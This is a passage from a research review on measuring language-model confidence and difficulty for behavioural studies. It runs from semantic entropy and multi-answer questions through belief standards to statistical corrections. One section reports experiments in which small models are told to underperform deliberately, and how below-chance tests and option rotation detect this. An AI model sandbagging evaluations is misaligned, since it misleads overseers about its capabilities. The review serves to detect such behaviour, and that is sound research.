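| Self-rated difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.466 | 0.390 | | |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.386 | 0.293 | | |
| Stated confidence, in words | 0.291 | 0.338 | | |
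| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

Self-rating probably did better than stated confidence because the model had to rate how hard the problem was "for a strong AI model", which is close to the study's definition of difficulty. The poor result for token entropy applies only to the version tested, an average over the whole solution. Most tokens in that average, as in Asad and colleagues' mean token probability, have little to do with whether the answer is right.

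The ranking of the signals depends on the task. Among the four models with complete data on each set, solution length (averaged over the rewordings) scored higher than disagreement on HARP (0.623 to 0.532) but lower on E2H-AMC (0.484 to 0.557). The order of the two forms of stated confidence also reversed. In a further test on reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge, disagreement across rewordings had correlations of 0.24 to 0.48, while the correlation for token entropy sometimes had the wrong sign. That test used only three models, so each question's difficulty seems to be based on the answers of just two other models.

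The last column, which covers the questions the model got wrong, is the most important one for studies of poor performance. No signal there had a correlation with difficulty above about 0.2, and the correlation was slightly higher for token entropy than for semantic entropy. The signals are therefore least informative about difficulty on the questions these studies need to explain.

The difficulty measure is noisy. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared how the groups ranked the questions. The median correlation was 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. With this much noise, a signal that perfectly tracked the difficulty shared by all models would correlate with the measured difficulty at about 0.94 on E2H-AMC and only about 0.78 on HARP. The correlation with difficulty for humans was 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP.

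Two HARP questions show that a single answer is weak evidence of how hard a question is for a model. Qwen3-8B got one question wrong in its original wording but right in all seven rewordings. It got the other right in its original wording but in only two of seven rewordings. Of the other five answers, three were wrong and two were unreadable. The method counts unreadable answers as disagreement, so formatting failures can make a question look harder.

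### Signals that track a model's own errors

Bao and colleagues' definition deliberately leaves out the model's own answers, so it can't measure how hard a question was for that model. Pishehvar and colleagues compared the two kinds of difficulty directly. Using 250 school word problems, they measured how well each signal from a small model, Gemma 3 1B, predicted its own errors and those of Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the AUROCs.

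| Signal | Errors of the 1B model | Errors of the 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.639 |
| Token probability | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| Number of steps in the official solution | 0.649 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy predicted the small model's own errors far better than the number of steps in the solution did, but it predicted the larger model's errors no better than the step count. This suggests that one model's semantic entropy helps predict other models' errors mainly because it reflects features of the question that affect them all.

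The same comparison overturned a result on artificial arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, but a simple score based on the number of digits and operations reached 0.839 and 0.830. The ten samples per question therefore added nothing beyond what could be learned from the text of the problem. Which measure is better can also depend on the number of samples. With ten samples, semantic entropy was better than token probability at predicting which word problems only the larger model would solve. With three, it was slightly worse (0.630 against 0.658).

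Token probability can also appear to fail because of the set-up. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model that answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, although five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 0.999, five draws at temperature 1 would all be D more than 99% of the time. The two results must therefore come from different prompts or settings.

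The length of a model's solution is related both to how hard students find a problem and to how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Its longer solutions were also less often correct. Length is therefore some evidence of difficulty for the model, but a long solution alone doesn't show that the problem was hard for it.

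They also trained probes on the model's internal activity before it began to answer. The probes' correlation with difficulty for humans stayed at about 0.83 at every level of reasoning effort, but their correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Part of the fall may be noise, since they estimated each success rate from only five attempts and the model failed less often at high effort.

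### Questions with several correct answers

Samples can also disagree because a model knows many answers. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built 12,000 questions in six subjects, with equal numbers having one, two, four and six correct answers. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who won a certain award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved.

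The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent. The semantic entropy row uses a version of the score in which higher means more confident.

| | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
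| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Sampling agreement was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Questions with more correct answers were easier, but the model appeared less sure on them. Agreement also fell more in the more knowledgeable model, by 15.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B compared with 5.6 points in the 8B version. Using agreement to compare the two would therefore understate the larger model's advantage.

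The entropy of the samples can be split to show the cause. If a model is right with probability *m*, then

$$H = h(m) + m\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $h(m)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the other two terms come from the spread among right answers and among wrong ones. Only $H_{\text{right}}$ grows with the number of correct answers a model knows.

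Suppose four people won an award in the period. A model that has learned all four winners and names each equally often has an entropy of 2 bits and an agreement of 0.25. A model that has learned none of them and guesses evenly among four other names has the same scores, so neither measure distinguishes the two. A model that has learned only one winner and always names her has an entropy of 0 and an agreement of 1, so both measures rate it as more confident than the model that has learned all four.

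Stated confidence and P(True) changed less, but that does not make them better measures. Across all the questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.558 for correctness, compared with 0.753 for sampling agreement and 0.767 for Wang and colleagues' remedy, which adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers. Capability tests usually come with an answer key, so a simpler solution is to use the share of samples that are correct. This directly measures how difficult a question is for the model, however many correct answers there are.

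### Instructed underperformance and the below-chance test

Low entropy can be as misleading as high entropy. Clinical psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use a below-chance test, which asks questions with fixed options. Someone who remembers nothing should score about as well as guessing would, so a patient who scores well below that usually knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

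*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with that instruction. Chance was 10%, and a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as clearly below it. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored that low, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

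Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Llama 3 8B followed it, but mostly by favouring certain letters, choosing E or F for 58% of its answers. If a model chooses position *j* with probability $q_j$ whatever the question says, and the right answer is there with frequency $a_j$, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_j q_j a_j$$

If right answers are spread evenly over ten positions, a model that chooses only by letter preference has an expected score of 10%, whichever letters it prefers. Favouring a letter can therefore lower a score to chance but not below it.

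Some of the models could avoid right answers despite the failure. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 12.0%, and Phi's to between 3.0% and 8.4%. The below-chance test also misses partial underperformance. To score 6%, a model that normally scores 50% would have to give wrong answers to about 88% of the questions it normally gets right. A model imitating a weaker one has no reason to score that low.

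The preference for E and F might have come from the way the questions were written. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options to check. When Llama was instructed to underperform, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and the entropy of its answer positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.972 to 0.681. Under that instruction, it chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, although the content at E had changed. After the rotation, it was right on 72.1% of questions when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

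This entropy describes the letters a model chooses across many questions, whereas semantic entropy describes repeated answers to one question, so the two can differ. When Cacioli drew five samples per question from the underperforming Llama, the most common answer made up only 47.4% of them on average. However, a model that always chose E would have zero entropy on both measures without using any knowledge. Rotating the options between samples and comparing the content of the answers would reveal this.

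A model that mostly gives the same letter may still be taking the questions into account. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), two Llama models that were simply told to underperform still did better on the questions they normally got right, although half or more of their answers were the same letter. When told to identify the right answer and then avoid it, Llama 3 8B chose option I 99.9% of the time and no longer did better on those questions. It gave the same letter when the prompt contained no question.

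### "Could not" and "would not"

A researcher needs more than high entropy or a few failures to conclude that a model could not answer a question. After ten failed attempts, the chance of success on the next could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and those attempts test only one prompt. The conclusion is stronger if the model also fails when the question is reworded, when it has time to reason, and when it is given context that should help it recall the fact, but it still applies only to the methods tried.

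To conclude that a model withheld an answer, a researcher needs evidence that it can answer the question under other conditions. It is not enough that the question is easy for other models, because models have different gaps in their knowledge. A shift towards certain answer letters shows that something other than the content is influencing the answers, but Cacioli notes that other high-pressure prompts might cause the same shift.

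High stated confidence followed by failure is also weak evidence of withholding, because ordinary overconfidence produces the same pattern. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine. They distinguished solved from unsolved conjectures with an AUROC of 0.714, though the margin of error is about 0.2 because there were so few successes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap in long agent tasks, where stated confidence at the halfway point averaged 77% and the success rate was 31%.

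There is little evidence on current frontier models. The underperformance experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which followed explicit instructions and answered without reasoning. A more capable model could choose plausible wrong answers spread evenly over the answer letters, which would leave position entropy unchanged. Bao and colleagues studied confidence signals in models of up to 120 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested only two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. To test whether their results hold for frontier models, researchers would need to have the models attempt the same hard tasks repeatedly, with and without an incentive to fail, and take several confidence measures in both conditions.

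## What a valid uncertainty covariate requires, and how to use several

Using several confidence measures in one study helps only if the researcher can say what each one measures. Adjusting for uncertainty relies on five claims: (1) the study has defined uncertainty; (2) different measures of it agree; (3) the measure doesn't just reflect an answer's length, style or position; (4) the measure predicts choices that a belief should guide; and (5) a given score means the same thing in every model and condition. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

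### Defining the quantity

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark articles and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend defining a phenomenon precisely enough to measure it and, where it has several parts, measuring each part separately. For uncertainty, the parts are the chance of being right, belief and commitment.

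A sycophancy study might define a settled answer as one the model gives in at least 90% of fresh conversations at temperature 1, across five neutral wordings of the question. Two researchers could test this definition by applying it separately to the same 50 questions and comparing their classifications. A definition based on "how confident the model is" would fail this test, because the researchers could choose different measures of confidence and classify the same answer differently.

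### Agreement beyond shared difficulty

Researchers should compare measures within one model and one set of questions, because pooling tasks can make measures correlate even if they don't correlate within any single task. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities, corrects for random error if the two measures' errors are independent. With reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.63, an observed correlation of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.69 between the underlying quantities, which is reasonable evidence that they overlap. An observed correlation of 0.10 implies only about 0.15, and researchers would then have to state which of the two quantities they mean by uncertainty.

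A high correlation can still come from a common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes this problem for capability benchmarks. Factor analysis infers a few underlying abilities, or factors, from the correlations among many scores. With language models, it tends to find one dominant factor that is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and treats the rest of each score as measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws alone.

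Difficulty can play the same role among confidence measures. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.6 with other models' error rates. With difficulty held fixed, their correlation is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.22$$

Most of their agreement then concerns things the researcher could have learned from other models. That may be enough for a study of capability, but it is weak evidence about what this model believes.

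### Length, style and answer position

Some confidence signals mostly measure how much the model wrote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3-8B, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" separated right from wrong mathematics answers with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

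The hedging words therefore added no information beyond answer length, though length may reflect real uncertainty. A behavioural study can run the same check by repeating its analysis with answer length as the only covariate. If the adjusted result is the same, the more elaborate measure has shown no benefit over length.

For multiple-choice questions, the test is to shuffle the options and count answers by content rather than by letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* did this for 48 hard science questions, using the original order and two random ones. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%.

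### Choices that a belief should guide

If a confidence measure captures what a model takes to be true, it should predict the model's behavior as well as the wording of its answers. Researchers can test this by letting the model abstain, place a bet under a stated scoring rule, or use the fact in another task. Some small Qwen models failed such a test by declining to answer more than a quarter of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

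Intervention gives stronger evidence than correlation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) altered models' internal activity to change their confidence, and the models then abstained at different rates. The study attributes 67% of the total effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in the models' policy for abstaining. Both calibrated confidence and stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

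The uncertainty measure should be chosen by a criterion other than how well it predicts the behaviour under study. A researcher who picks the measure that best predicts flips, and then reports that uncertainty explains flips, has assumed the conclusion. A measure that meets such a criterion may still capture either belief or commitment, which Kumaran had to separate statistically.

### The same score in different models

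A measure that works in one model can measure something different in another. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. In the tuned models, 68.4% of confident errors were rigid, meaning that repeated samples gave the same invented name or fact.

Reasoning can change what a measure means even when the model's weights stay the same. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, using a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on answer-token probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. Althoubi interprets this to mean that higher confidence predicts error once the model reasons. But the coefficient could also turn negative because the other signals already contain the useful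 information, so the raw relationship may not have reversed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the coefficient was negative in both modes.

Cut-offs transfer especially poorly between models. Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to one family of models and applied it to others. It usually still ranked answers well, but its calibration was sometimes very poor. The formula fitted to Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for the formula fitted to Olmo 3 itself. A study that counts every answer above 0.9 as "certain" may therefore select firm answers in one model and ordinary ones in another.

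To check whether a measure means the same thing across models and conditions, a researcher can plot it against another measure separately for each model and condition. If a stated confidence of 90% goes with an average agreement of 0.85 in model A but 0.50 in model B, at least one of the measures means something different in the two models, and adjusting for either alone could create a false difference between them.

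### Firm false beliefs and lucky guesses

These tests don't require the measure to predict correctness, because a model can firmly hold a false belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy barely separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.58), while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. The paper attributes this to models inheriting popular misconceptions and asserting them with confidence. If so, semantic entropy correctly measured the models' uncertainty, which was low even when they were wrong.

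Tan and colleagues' work on self-consistent errors supports the same distinction. They improved error detection by adding a probe on the hidden states of a second model as that model processed the first model's answer. For one set of self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination used none of the 7B model's states and had an AUROC of 0.869. A detector can therefore find a model's errors very well without using anything from inside that model, but such a detector is a poor candidate for a measure of what the model believes.

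Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes repeated answers agree more often than at temperature 1, so some errors that meet their definition are not firm beliefs. Suppose a one-token answer has a 90% probability at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the other 10%. At temperature 0.5, the answer's probability rises to about 99%, and the chance that 15 draws all agree rises from 21% to 83%.

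Reasoning makes repeated errors more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to a question and $n_a$ the number that give wrong answer *a*. Six wrong answers split four, one and one give 0.4, and six identical ones give 1. With reasoning on, the average rose in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on one mathematics set. It also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which the model erred at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the change doesn't just reflect a harder set of remaining errors. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%.

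Agreement between models does not prove that an answer is true either. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, when their general preferences for certain letters would have produced a match 31% of the time. These results don't conflict, because the second study's figure counts only questions that both models missed, and four options leave only three wrong answers to choose from.

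Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. They can make a perfect measure of what a model knows look like a mediocre predictor of correctness. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of one set of four-option questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 18% of them, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect measure of its knowledge would rank the known answers above every wrong one but tie the lucky guesses with the wrong answers. Its AUROC would be 0.47 plus half of 0.53, or about 0.735.

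### Standards for attributing belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. They look for an internal representation of truth, which a probe might read, because a model's behaviour is limited and researchers can't pay it to bet honestly. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

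Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. It can be wrong on others. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and can discover the speaker's mistakes about economics later. Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on settled questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

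Coherence requires consistent answers across rewordings and logical combinations. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, it should give the claim's negation about 0.2. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Part of the argument for uniformity is practical, since researchers couldn't otherwise read beliefs on questions they haven't already checked. There is some evidence against uniformity, because the direction that represents truth in a model's internal activity can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

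The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. If researchers pushed the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that would be good evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should persist or change during a conversation, which is the question that matters most for a sycophancy study.

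Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as the same kind of mental state that helps explain human action. On that reading, a valid measure must do more than predict well. Models learn to imitate human reports of confidence, so a model's report can sound right without coming from a corresponding state. A probe that predicts truth from internal activity might be detecting some other attitude that happens to correlate with truth.

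Herrmann and Levinstein could accept much of this, since they too allow that models may have no beliefs. But they consider it useful to treat a representation as a belief if it meets the four standards well enough, whereas Keeling and Street want evidence that the state exists and that the measure tracks it. A covariate can often be useful even if it meets only Herrmann and Levinstein's weaker requirement. For example, if answers that are stable across rewordings flip less often, that finding holds whatever one calls the stability. Claiming that a model abandoned what it believed requires the evidence Keeling and Street want, which output measures alone have not supplied.

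### Combining several estimates

The simplest way to use several measures is to choose them in advance and report the result under each. If model B looks 6 points more sycophantic than model A after adjusting for sampling agreement, but 2 points less after adjusting for stated confidence, readers should see both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement.

When measures differ only by random error, one can correct another. An instrument, in the statistical sense used here, is a second measure that shares the true quantity with the first but not its errors. Return to models A and B, which are equally sycophantic but differ by 0.3 in uncertainty, with a raw gap of 12 points. Within each model, let true uncertainty have a variance of 0.04, and let the first measure $Z_1$ add error with the same variance. An ordinary regression divides the covariance of flips with $Z_1$ (0.016) by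 the variance of $Z_1$ (0.08). The resulting slope is 0.2, half the true one. With a second measure $Z_2$, the researcher calculates

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{flip}, Z_2)}{\text{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2)} = \frac{0.016}{0.04} = 0.4$$

The errors drop out of the denominator because they are independent. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points, leaves no false gap.

| Adjustment | Slope | False gap, in points |
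|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 |
| $Z_1$ alone | 0.20 | 6 |
| $Z_2$ as instrument, independent errors | 0.40 | 0 |
| $Z_2$ as instrument, shared error covariance of 0.03 | 0.23 | 5.1 |

The last row is close to what happens when both scores come from the same samples. If the model happens to name city A more often than usual in a batch of ten, sampling agreement is too high and semantic entropy is too low, so using one as an instrument for the other gives roughly the uncorrected answer. Two separate batches have independent sampling error, and rewording the question for the second also reduces errors specific to one phrasing. However, the instrument roughly doubles the standard error of the slope in this example, and it doesn't correct a measure that understates one model's uncertainty relative to the other's.

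Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, applied this method to ratings of how much AI could help with the tasks in different occupations. Using Claude Sonnet's ratings as an instrument for Claude Haiku's raised the estimated link with wages from 0.080 to 0.100. The two Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other, but only at 0.31 to 0.41 with GPT-4o mini's. Espinal Maya therefore prefers instruments from the same model family. This is risky because models from one developer may agree partly through shared errors, which would make the method invalid.

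With three measures, a researcher can fit a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that accounts for their correlations. If the errors are independent, the reliability of the first measure is

$$r_1 = \frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{\rho_{23}}$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between measures 1 and 2, and so on. Correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for $\rho_{12}$, $\rho_{13}$ and $\rho_{23}$ give reliabilities of 0.75, 0.48 and 0.33. If measures 1 and 2 share samples and this raises their correlation to 0.8, the formula rates measure 1 as perfect (1.0) and lowers measure 3 to 0.25. The latent variable has then absorbed the shared error.

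These formulas don't suit a covariate with categories, such as "knows" and "doesn't know", because its errors depend on the true category. A true "knows" can only be misread as "doesn't know". *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) offers a method for this case that uses three or more imperfect labels. The method allows the labels' errors to share causes, such as a difficult text, if the analysis includes measured features that capture those causes. With more than three labels, researchers can partly test the assumption that the errors are otherwise independent. Treating a majority vote of the labels as the truth is not enough, because the remaining errors can still correlate with the outcome.

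Simulation-extrapolation needs only one measure, but the researcher must know how large its error is. The researcher adds noise to the measure, records how the result worsens, and extends the trend back to zero error. In the example, the false gap is 6 points with the original error variance, 8 with twice as much and 9 with three times as much. At zero error, the correct curve through these points gives a gap of zero, but a quadratic curve gives 3 points, so the choice of curve matters. For sampling agreement, a researcher can double the sampling variance by using only five of the ten samples.

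Combining signals to predict correctness is a different task, and it may help little. Althoubi's six-signal formula had an average AUROC 0.012 higher than sampling agreement when the test included the questions used for fitting, but it did not improve on sampling agreement on the other four sets.

### Access limits and the choice of estimator

For closed models that return only text, researchers can use only stated confidence, repeated answers and repeated true-or-false verdicts, and they sometimes cannot control the settings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* extended its tests to Claude models but could not set the temperature or turn off internal reasoning, and it drew 10 samples per question instead of the 50 in its main study. Its agreement figures for Claude and GPT-4.1 are therefore not comparable. Even when a setting is available, it may have no effect. Althoubi describes an earlier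 attempt to switch off a hosted model's reasoning, in which the provider accepted the instruction but ignored it. Researchers should check that a setting changes the output, and record the exact model version.

For reasoning models, each sample should include a new chain of reasoning, because a fixed chain would already have determined the answer. Generating these chains takes a lot of compute, so studies usually use stated confidence instead. Stated confidence needs checking, however. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six laboratories stated a confidence of 80 or above for 72% of their wrong answers in one condition.

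The table gives a starting point for common research questions. For studies of pressure, it assumes a matched control without the user's objection.

| Research question | First estimator | Second check | When to measure | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does pressure overturn settled answers? | Sampling agreement, by meaning and in the format of the test | Token probability in the original prompt; for closed or reasoning models, a second batch with reworded questions | Before the objection, in separate conversations | Too few samples to show that an answer is settled |
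| Does one model yield more than another at equal uncertainty? | Sampling agreement at the same temperature | A second batch as an instrument, and the result under stated confidence | Before the objection | A score that means different things in the two models |
| Did the model update too far on new evidence? | Calibrated token probability; for closed or reasoning models, repeated stated probabilities | A differently worded request for a probability | Before and after, with the same request | Scores near 1, or stated confidence that reflects commitment |
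| Is a false statement a lie? | Agreement across neutral rewordings | Truth rating in a fresh conversation, and tasks that depend on the fact | Outside the pressured conversation | A belief that changes with context, or a trained reflex |
| Is the model unable to answer, or withholding? | Share of correct answers over repeated attempts and prompts | Error rates of comparable models | With and without an incentive to fail | A model that also distorts its confidence |
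| How hard is a question for models in general? | Error rates of other models | Disagreement across rewordings | Before any experimental treatment | Errors that the models share |
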